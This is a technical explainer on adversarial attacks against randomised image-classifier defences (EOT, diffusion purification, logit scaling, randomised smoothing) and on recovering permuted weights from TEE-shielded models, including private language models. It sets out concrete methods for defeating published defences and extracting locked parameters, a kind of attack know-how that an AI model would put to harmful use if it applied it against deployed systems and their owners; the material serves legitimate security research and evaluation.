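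To see what averaging adds, suppose a defender has two linear scores and picks one at random for each query, with equal odds. A positive score gives the label "+". At x, both scores are 0.2, and their gradients are (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.12 and wants the label "−".

An attacker who computes a single gradient and happens to draw the first score lowers x₁ by 0.12 and raises x₂ by 0.12. The first score falls to 0.2 − 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.16, which flips the label. The second falls to 0.2 + 0.12 − 0.24 = 0.08, which leaves the label at "+", so the attack works on half of all queries. An attacker who follows the average gradient, (0, −2), leaves x₁ unchanged and raises x₂ by 0.12, which lowers both scores to −0.04. The margin is smaller, but the attack works on every query.

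### When averaging is unnecessary

In this example, the attacker could also succeed without averaging, by taking many small steps, such as 120 steps of 0.001 with one draw for each. Every step raises x₂, which ends up at its limit. The steps in x₁ go up or down depending on the draw and mostly cancel, so x₁ typically ends within about 0.01 of where it started. Both labels flip as long as x₁ has moved by less than 0.04. PGD with small steps therefore does some of the averaging itself.

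Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to break several randomised defences in 2018, including one that randomly resized and padded inputs and one that randomly dropped hidden activations. Later tests of similar defences gave similar results. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attacked BaRT on four ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was between 23% and 31% when the attacker used PGD without accounting for the random transformations, and at most 11% when the attacker used EOT with BPDA, which handles the transformations that have no usable derivative.

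Those comparisons do not show whether the averaging was necessary, because the adaptive attacks also included the transformations in the gradient. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov, Fawaz and Papernot argued that many defences that randomise the input have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports a similar result for a model with random features. EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, apparently because the gradient from a single draw was good enough. The model's robustness was also stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts.

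A fair comparison should fix the total number of gradients, because 1,000 steps with one draw each use as many gradients as 100 steps with ten. If the longer attack does equally well, the defence gets little protection from its randomness, and any robustness must come from elsewhere, such as adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that a defence rarely benefits from randomness unless there is a principled reason to include it, and found that randomness makes a defence notoriously difficult to evaluate.

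### When the average gives the wrong direction

Averaging the gradients can also weaken an attack, even when the average is exact. Suppose the two scores at x are both 0.1 and have gradients (1, −0.2) and (−1, −0.2). The average gradient is (0, −0.2). With the same budget of 0.12, following it lowers both scores only to 0.076, so neither label changes and the ensemble looks robust. But an attacker who targets only the first score can lower it to 0.1 − 0.12 − 0.024 = −0.044, which makes the ensemble answer wrongly on half of all queries. This is the best available attack, because no perturbation within the budget flips both labels.

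Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this kind of failure matters in practice. They found, in theory and in experiments, that evaluations using the adaptive attacks of the time overestimated the robustness of randomised ensembles. Their own attack, ARC, broke BAT, a randomised-ensemble defence published by Pinot and colleagues in 2020. BAT's apparent advantage had come from being tested with an unsuitable attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag still consider randomised ensembles worth developing because they need little compute to run, but call for designs with provable robustness.

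An attacker can often avoid the problem by computing the gradient for each member separately and measuring the error rate each candidate perturbation would cause. This is practical for a handful of models but much harder when the draw is a large array of random noise, as in diffusion purification.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses one to clean each input:

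1. Add enough random noise to drown out a small perturbation while leaving the main content of the image recoverable.
2. Run the diffusion model for dozens of steps to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

*DiffAttack* (2023) identifies three obstacles for an attacker. Gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through many steps, the random noise makes them vary widely, and backpropagation uses a lot of memory because it normally stores the intermediate results of every step.

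The original evaluation of DiffPure reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To save memory, it used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results by solving an equation backwards. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned this evaluation because the accuracy of the adjoint gradient depends on the numerical solver, and because nobody had thoroughly compared attacks that used the full gradient. A high robust accuracy could therefore have come from a poor gradient or an unsuitable attack.

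Later evaluations used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computing time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined it with PGD and 10 draws per step, and found that DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, were less robust than their designers had claimed. The paper did not use AutoAttack, partly because Nie and colleagues had found that its version for randomised models sometimes did worse than the standard version. An attack designed for randomness should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so this was a sign that the evaluation was unreliable.

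*DiffAttack* runs the forward and backward passes one segment at a time to save memory. It also adds a second loss that pushes the intermediate images away from a correct reconstruction, and this loss is less prone to vanishing gradients than the classifier's loss.

*ADBM* (2024) also attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, many draws and many steps, and then varied the number of denoising steps. Using fewer denoising steps considerably reduced both ordinary accuracy and robustness with DDPM sampling, but hardly changed robustness with DDIM sampling. A long chain of denoising steps increases the compute needed for the attack, but at least with DDIM it does not seem to be what makes the model robust.

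Even an attacker with exact gradients still has to deal with the randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that EOT on these models is closer to a transfer attack than to a true white-box attack, because the attacker computes a perturbation on some draws and uses it on another. Perturbations computed under different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and averaging raised the correlation only slightly. That is still more than four times the roughly 0.018 typical of two unrelated patterns in a 3,072-value image. As with transfer between separately trained networks, slight agreement across thousands of values can be enough for the attack to succeed.

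The low correlation is also not entirely a fault of EOT. For an attacker who can't know the next draw, the average gradient is the correct gradient of the expected loss, although the best direction for any one draw may be very different. Using more draws reduces the error in the average but doesn't remove the uncertainty about which draw comes next.

Taking more draws requires a lot of compute. Guesmi and Shafique measured DiffPure at 17 seconds per ImageNet image at its strongest setting, and their hardware did not have enough memory to compute its full gradient. At that speed, an attack with 40 steps and 10 draws per step would take almost two hours per image for the forward passes alone. These time and memory requirements probably explain why some early evaluations relied on approximate gradients or few draws.

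### Filters with conflicting gradients

Guesmi and Shafique accept that EOT defeats most randomised defences, and blame this on what they call gradient consensus. If the gradients for different draws point in similar directions, averaging them gives the attacker a direction that works on all of them. They measure the consensus between two draws by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

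Γ = [ (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) ]².

The DRIFT defence puts four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each query. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. The developer trains the filters to preserve correct labels and resist attacks computed on the bare classifier, and penalises them when their gradients align with one another.

Training the filters with the penalties raised robust accuracy on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 8.47% to 56.74% under a 40-step PGD attack with five draws per step and a budget of 4/255. Guesmi and Shafique also report 64.17% against an attack that adds BPDA, but that attack is weaker because it replaces the exact derivative of the differentiable filters with an approximate one.

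Five draws are too few to estimate the average well, as the robust accuracies in Guesmi and Shafique's own follow-up test show:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, going from five to 20 draws cut robust accuracy by a third, and accuracy was still falling at 20. There are only four filters, so an attacker with white-box access can run all four and compute the average exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. Five random draws take more computation than this and include all four filters only about 23% of the time. The exact average should therefore work at least about as well as 20 draws, with a fifth of the computation.

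The theoretical argument for DRIFT has a similar gap. Under smoothness assumptions, Guesmi and Shafique bound how well a perturbation computed on one filter transfers to the others. An attacker who uses EOT computes the perturbation on all the filters together, so the bound does not apply.

They also tried Square Attack with a limit of 5,000 queries, which left 77.30% robust accuracy on the same model. That attacker was unaware of the defence and did not average, so it often compared scores from different filters. All these results come from DRIFT's own designers. The most useful outside test would attack the exact average, and also individual filters in case the average misses something.

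### Randomised scores against query attacks

Randomness can hinder an attacker more when the attacker has only scores, because estimating a gradient from scores means measuring small differences. In the finite-difference example with the two-unit network, the attacker compared scores of 0.21 and 0.19 and divided by 0.02 to get a slope of 1. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score, the standard error of the slope is about 3.5, much larger than the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.5 requires repeating each query 50 times, so a gradient that needed four queries now needs 200.

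*Output Randomization* (2021) uses this effect against ZOO, a finite-difference attack, by adding Gaussian noise to the logits. When the noise was also present during training, it reduced accuracy only slightly over a wide range of noise levels. The networks had learned to make the logit of the predicted class about 100 times larger than the others.

Random Logit Scaling, the defence of Dashtbani and colleagues, avoids any loss of accuracy by multiplying all the logits by a random positive number m. If two classes have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the ratio between the returned probabilities is

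p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

Multiplying the logits by a random positive number m at each query never changes the order of the class probabilities, but it does change the gap between them. In a two-class example with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the returned probability of the first class is 55% when m is 0.5 and 98% when m is 10. An attacker who has changed a small square of pixels can't easily tell whether the change or the new value of m moved the score.

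With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. When m ranged from 0.5 to 10, its success rate fell to about 60%. The attacker can respond by sending each candidate k times and averaging the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues tried this against their own defence and earlier ones, with the following success rates:

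| Defence | 1 draw | 10 draws | 25 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% | 72.20% | 74.07% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% | 70.13% | 73.24% |
| Input noise | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 92.79% | 83.69% |
| Logit noise | 56.51% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 88.94% | 84.36% |

The tests with up to 10 draws used 2,000 images and no more than 1,000 attack steps, while those with 25 or more used 1,000 images, so the two halves of the table are not exactly comparable. Even so, averaging clearly restores much of the attacker's lost success. Against input noise, success fell when draws increased from 25 to 100, although the averages became more accurate. The likely reason is the query limit, since 100 draws per step allow only 100 steps in 10,000 queries. With a higher limit, success against logit scaling might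 also continue to rise. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness, but note that this makes the attack more expensive and easier to detect.

The attacker may not need to average, because scaling the logits does not affect AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio. Suppose the three highest logits are 3, 2 and 0. The gap between the first and second is a third of the gap between the first and third, and this is still true if the defender returns 15, 10 and 0. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and sees the scaled logits. This attacker could run Square Attack on the ratio and get a repeatable value from a single query, as long as the returned numbers are precise enough. They argue that their defence should also work against other losses because it corrupts the scores those losses use, but the difference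 of logits ratio should be an exception.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, abandoned randomness because attackers can average it away. Their defence always returns the same altered probabilities for the same input. It chooses them so that the gradient an attacker would infer from the scores, ∇f̃, points away from the true one, ∇f:

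minimise ∇f · ∇f̃ subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ 0.5,

where f is the gap between the top two probabilities, p is the true list of probabilities and p̃ is the altered one. A separate correction ensures that the top class stays the same. The defence has to compute derivatives of the logits for every query, which adds about 15% to the running time.

They tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 1,000 queries. One averaged 10 answers per step and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other used Pendulum, which reverses the search direction whenever the search stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. Dashtbani and colleagues had designed Pendulum to attack AAA, an earlier deterministic defence, and had used it to raise Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

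Javeri and colleagues report a worst-case success rate of 30.12% among the adaptive attacks. But ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images against the same model and defence, so both adaptive versions were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve. This is expected for averaging, because the defence gives the same answer all 10 times and nine of the queries are wasted. A more serious adaptive attack would exploit how the defence selects its answers.

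The explanation for the defence's success is also incomplete. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on 10 CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true and inferred gradients stayed at about 25° to 28°. The cosine of such an angle is about 0.9, so a small step along the inferred gradient would still have about 90% of the effect of an equal step along the true gradient. On ImageNet, many of the angles were near 50°, which would leave about 64%. Javeri and colleagues caution that the measured angles do not show why attacks fail.

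In the same experiment, Square Attack with 10 draws defeated Random Logit Scaling on 36.19% of images. This isn't an independent test, because Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers, and the results for gradient confusion also come from its own designers. The limit of 1,000 queries restricted the attack too, because the 100 draws per step that worked best against logit scaling from 0.5 to 10 would have allowed only 10 steps.

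Both defences leave the predicted label unchanged, so neither hinders label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump. Those attacks usually need thousands of queries, so a strict query limit would do more to stop them than any change to the scores.

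## What randomness can and cannot give a defender

A random draw protects a model only if the attacker can't see the result before choosing how to change the input, and the protection shrinks if the attacker can try again. Suppose a defender picks one of two classifiers with equal odds for each query, and that for a particular input the attacker can fool either classifier, but no permitted change fools both. The two scores with conflicting gradients in the previous section are an example.

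An attacker who sees which classifier the defender has drawn before acting can pick the change that fools it and succeeds every time. An attacker who knows every parameter of both classifiers, but only the odds of the draw, has to commit to one change and succeeds half the time. If this attacker can submit the input n times and the defender draws again each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 75% after two tries and 99.9% after ten.

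In practice, a defender can accidentally reveal the random draw to an attacker, for example by using a random-number generator that returns to the same seed every time the software restarts.

### Persistent attackers and fixed draws

Repetition also makes weak attacks useful. If an adversarial example has a 10% chance of working on each try, its chance of working at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten tries and just over 90% for 22. A test that submits each input once would still give the model an expected accuracy of 90% on this example. The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying after failures. A spammer who loses the account after three flagged messages has only a 27% chance of getting one through.

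Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label and can submit the same input each time. If the model makes a fresh random draw for each query and classifies the input correctly with probability p, it classifies it correctly all N times with probability p^N. If the defender instead makes one draw and reuses it for every query, the average accuracy on a single try is the same, but repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

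Researchers compared fresh and fixed noise in randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Under repeated tries, fresh noise was less robust than fixed noise at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original work.

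Fixing the draw is risky because an attacker may learn it. In the two-classifier example, that would raise the success rate of a single try from a half to 1. To test this risk in practice, Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against three defences, each with fresh and with fixed draws. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that cleans inputs with an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an input is, their robustness was nearly identical.

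DiffPure, the diffusion-based defence, behaved differently. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns restored the original 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, which is reasonable but doesn't explain the 21-point drop with a single pattern. An attacker who knows that there are only three patterns can average over them exactly, so three patterns shouldn't protect a model much. The return to 88% with so few patterns suggests that the changing noise was partly disrupting the attack, which fits the later finding that DiffPure was less robust than its designers had claimed.

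A theoretical result also shows why fixing the draws can be safe. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with high probability, a majority vote over a large enough fixed set of random draws has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the randomised classifier it replaces, though this guarantee does not extend to a single fixed draw.

Randomness also makes defences harder to test. An evaluator can't easily check whether the loss is smooth, and gradient-free attacks, which often expose gradient masking, become less effective. For deterministic models, Lucas and colleagues use a much simpler check. They try every point on a grid within a one- to six-dimensional slice of the inputs near an image, and see whether PGD finds the same vulnerable images as the grid search does.

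When Lucas and colleagues attacked an undefended model, PGD with ten restarts found every image that any of their search methods had shown to be vulnerable. They then tested k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Against this defence, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images, 20 restarts found 91%, and a grid search found 95%. This is a case of gradient masking. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version of it.

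### When a mixture beats a single classifier

Game theory offers a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on disrupting the attack algorithm. If the defender commits to one classifier and the attacker moves second, the attacker can exploit that classifier's weaknesses. With a mixed strategy, the defender commits only to the odds of using each classifier. Similarly, in matching pennies, a player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who knows it, but would lose only half the rounds on average by tossing the coin.

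Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, applied this idea to classifiers with two classes. Their attacker incurs a penalty λ for each input changed, which represents computing effort or the risk of detection. They proved that, with this penalty, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack can each be the best response to the other. The attacker's best move is to push inputs near the decision boundary across it. A strip on the "+" side of the boundary then contains only inputs of class "−", so the defender's best response is to relabel that strip. This changes which inputs are worth attacking, and the cycle starts again.

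Pinot and colleagues also proved that a defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by mixing it with the best response to the optimal attack against it. In one of their examples, eight inputs are vulnerable at first. Adversarial training protects five of them but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. An equal mixture of the two classifiers leaves two inputs fully vulnerable, while six of the old attacks and three new ones work half the time, for an expected total of 6.5 successful attacks.

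They turned the proof into BAT, the randomised ensemble that ARC later broke. BAT uses an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and otherwise uses a second network, trained normally on adversarial examples against the first. They reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) treats BAT as a case where only the first network has any robustness. On the 58% of images where the first network is vulnerable, an attacker can target it and succeed at least 80% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker can target the second network and succeed 20% of the time. The error rate is then at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8%, so robust accuracy can't exceed about 45%, which makes the reported 55% implausible.

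Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture helps. At each input, they compare the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some permitted change, and the largest probability of drawing one that a single change fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap. In the two-classifier example, the first probability is 1 and the second is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. Averaged over the data,

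error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap,

where every error is the rate under the best attack. A mixture therefore beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the amount by which the average member is worse than the best one.

In one example, no linear classifier can get the error below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. The gain can be much larger in principle. In another example, an input lies near infinitely many possible straight boundaries, and the attacker must move it in a different direction to cross each one. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers, but a single change to the input almost never fools one chosen at random. At the other extreme, if the boundaries are parallel, a change that fools the most robust of the classifiers the attacker can fool also fools the rest of them. The mixture's error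 is then the average of its members' errors, so the defender does at least as well using the best member alone.

### Why a deterministic classifier can do as well

The same paper proves that, for every randomised classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier returns "+" whenever the probability that the randomised one would answer "+" is above a fixed threshold.

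With two equally likely classifiers, there are two such rules to consider. The "either" rule returns "+" if at least one classifier does, and the "both" rule returns "+" only if both do. Suppose the attacker can change an input of class "+" to fool either classifier, but not both at once. The randomised model then fails half the time, the "either" rule never fails, and the "both" rule always fails. For a similar input of class "−", the "either" rule always fails and the "both" rule never does. If one change fools both classifiers, all three models fail, and if the attacker can fool neither, all three classify the input correctly. For every input, the randomised model's error rate is therefore the average of the two rules' error rates. The same is true over the whole dataset, so one of the rules must do at least as well as the randomised model.

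This does not contradict the advantage of mixtures over their members, because the threshold rule is usually not in the defender's original set of classifiers. Combining two linear classifiers with the "either" rule gives a boundary with a corner, which no linear classifier has. The 1/4 error in the example above was therefore an improvement only over linear classifiers. The threshold rule also has to run every member for each query, so a defender with little computing power may still prefer the random choice.

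Pinot's result needs a different explanation, because the set of classifiers in that paper is large enough to contain the "either" and "both" rules. Randomising helps there because the attacker is penalised for each attack. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.3, half of the inputs are of class "+" and half of class "−", and the attacker can fool either classifier on each input but not both. Attacking the randomised model gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per input. Against either threshold rule, the attacker leaves one class alone and gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on each input of the other, an average of 0.35. Randomising makes each attack less worthwhile, but this matters only when attacks are penalised, because without the penalty the average gain is 0.5 in both cases.

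The equivalence also fails with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five inputs of different classes arranged in a ring. The attacker can change either input of any neighbouring pair into the same altered input, and a deterministic classifier has to give that altered input one label. It can protect at most two of the five inputs, so its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose between the two neighbouring labels with equal odds, which protects every input half the time and reduces the error to 1/2.

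Two classes can't produce this example, because neighbours in the ring must belong to different classes and an odd number of inputs can't alternate between two labels. The paper constructs datasets where the advantage of randomising approaches 50 percentage points, and identifies structures that a dataset must have for randomising to help at all. These results cover the best possible classifiers on finite sets of points. They show that randomness can help when there are many classes, but not that existing randomised networks benefit from it.

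### Randomised smoothing

A defender can also use random noise to define an answer that hardly varies. In randomised smoothing, the defender starts with any classifier f, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c), where the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value.

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, because the probabilities depend on the noise distribution and not on any one draw. With two classes, it thresholds the probability of one class at one half.

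Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing this answer. If f returns the most common class on noisy copies with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same class for every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

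Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all two-class classifiers that return the right class on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of correct answers falls to

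Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker with all the parameters and unlimited computing power, since no knowledge of f could reveal a weakness worse than the one in the proof. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius is the largest that anyone could prove from p_A and p_B alone.

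For a neural network, however, nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the defender has to estimate it from samples and use a lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the right label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.55. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the sampling, the certificate is correct whenever the procedure returns one. If the samples are too evenly divided, the procedure abstains.

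Sampling can also make the classifier's answer wrong near the edge of the certified region, which helps an attacker who keeps trying. At a distance of 0.6 in the example, the worst-case classifier is right on only 53% of noisy copies. A vote of 100 copies would be wrong about a quarter of the time, so a few tries would probably succeed. A vote of 10,000 would almost never be wrong. Reusing the same noise would keep repeated tries from helping, but if the attacker knows that noise, the certificate no longer applies, because the attacker can tailor the input to those draws.

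Noise strong enough to give a large radius also makes ordinary images harder to classify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues reported these approximate figures for ImageNet in 2019, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
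|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee is much weaker for an L∞ budget, because the L2 radius must be divided by the square root of the number of input values. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to about 3/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than half of 1/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Many ImageNet attacks use an L∞ budget of 4/255. Covering that budget would take an L2 radius of about 6, twice the largest in the table.

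More recently, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, set a separate noise level for each pixel, so that the model can tolerate more noise where the image contains less useful information. The certified region then extends further along the noisier pixels, but the largest ball that fits inside it still depends on the pixel with the least noise. The paper reports improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This gain is relative, equivalent to an increase from 10% to about 28%, for example, and it occurs at radii where earlier methods certified few images.

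## When the parameters are permuted

Retraining and random draws change the function that an attacker has to differentiate, but reordering a network's hidden units only changes where each parameter is stored. Reordering therefore gives no protection against evasion on its own. It can help if the attacker sees the reordered weights but doesn't know how to restore the original order. Several systems for running private models on users' devices depend on the attacker not knowing this.

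### Why the gradient stays the same

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and σ is the activation function, such as ReLU:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

By the chain rule, its input gradient is

∇x f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) wᵢ.

Suppose the developer applies a function-preserving permutation, reordering the units and moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and output weight together. The sums for the output and its gradient still contain the same terms in a different order, so both are unchanged for every x. The loss depends on x only through f, so its gradient is unchanged too. In a deeper network, every unit in the next layer computes a sum of this kind, so the developer has to reorder the incoming weights of each one to match.

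A set of n units can be ordered in n! ways, since there are n choices for the first position, n − 1 for the second and so on. For 768 units, the width of the small language model BERT-Base, that is about 10^1884 orderings. Each ordering gives a network with a different parameter list but the same gradients.

The two-unit network, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units together with their output weights gives

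f(x) = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At (1.0, 0.4) this is −1.4 + 1.6 = 0.2, and the gradient is −(1, 1) + (2, −1) = (1, −2), both the same as before. Swapping the units but leaving the output weights in place gives a different model:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At the same point, g is −0.2 and its gradient is (−1, 2). The label has changed from "+" to "−" although the input is the same. In this small network the mismatched swap reverses the sign of every score, while in a larger one it would usually scramble the output.

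An attacker with a correctly reordered copy of a network has full white-box access, and adversarial examples computed on either network also work on the other. For the same reason, attackers who extract a network's parameters through queries don't need to recover the order of its hidden units.

### What reordering does disturb

Some attacks alter the model instead of the input, by flipping bits in the memory that holds its parameters. These attacks depend on where each parameter is stored. Suppose an attacker has found, on a copy of the two-unit network, that reversing the sign of the first stored weight does the most damage. In the original order, this turns a 2 into a −2, and the score at (1.0, 0.4) falls from 0.2 to −1.4. In the swapped order, the first stored weight is a 1, and reversing its sign raises the score to 1.6, which leaves the label at "+". To do the same damage, the attacker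 would first have to find where the 2 is now stored.

Averaging two models position by position also fails when their units are in different orders. The two-unit network and its correctly swapped copy compute the same function, but their average has two units with weights (1.5, 0) and output weights of 0, so it returns 0 for every input. Averaging versions saved during a single training run avoids this problem because each unit keeps its position.

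Finally, computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the sum. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 would give 101. In practice such differences are far too small to change a label unless the input is almost exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker can allow for them by leaving a small margin past the boundary.

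### Locked weights on an untrusted processor

A mismatched permutation breaks the network for anyone who can't undo it, so a developer can use one to prevent unauthorized use. The usual setting is a private model that runs on a customer's device, where the customer can read anything in ordinary memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are common examples. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, report that running a whole network inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Some recent graphics processors (GPUs) have a TEE of their own, but these are mostly server models. Developers therefore split the work between the TEE and an ordinary GPU:

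1. Before deployment, the developer permutes and rescales the weights of each layer and stores the key in the TEE.
2. The GPU, which the customer can observe, multiplies the input by the locked weights.
3. The TEE restores the order and scale of the results, applies the non-linear functions and starts the next layer.

For a layer with n inputs and n units, the GPU does n² multiplications, while the TEE needs only about n operations to undo the lock. The lock has to take fewer than n² operations to undo, because otherwise the TEE could do the original multiplication itself without the GPU.

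An attacker who differentiates the locked weights without unlocking them gets a useless gradient. The mismatched version of the two-unit network has the gradient (−1, 2), so an attacker trying to lower the score would move to (1.1, 0.3). That move raises the real network's score from 0.2 to 0.5.

ShadowNet (2023) permutes and rescales the filters of a convolutional network and adds a mask. TransLinkGuard (2024) protects language models with a separate set of secret permutations for each layer. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain how it works in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Most of the permutations cancel as the data passes through the layer on the GPU, but the last matrix in each layer works only with inputs in a secret order, which only the TEE can supply. If the TEE simply reordered the numbers, the customer could find the permutation by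 comparing them before and after. The TEE therefore adds a random mask m before reordering, and later subtracts the mask's effect, mW, from the GPU's result.

Computing mW for a new random mask takes a full matrix multiplication. A practical system can avoid this by computing mW for a small number of masks in advance, then mixing them with fresh random coefficients for each query. Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut lets an attacker recover the permutation. Every mask the TEE mixes from K prepared ones lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, and an attacker who observes enough queries can identify that subspace and use it to find the permutation. They recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes.

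### Matching weights to a public checkpoint

A second line of attack uses knowledge of the private model's origin. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers fine-tune a public checkpoint, which an attacker can also download. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) showed that access to this checkpoint makes the hidden order easy to recover.

Each unit's incoming weights form a vector. Permutation moves these vectors to new positions and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, because the private model relies on abilities that the checkpoint already has, and the weight changes tend to be small and confined to a few dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between fine-tuned vectors and the public ones. The distance between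 a fine-tuned vector and its own original averaged 0.0006, an angle of about 2°. The next closest public vector was at 0.80, or about 78°, and a random one was nearly at a right angle.

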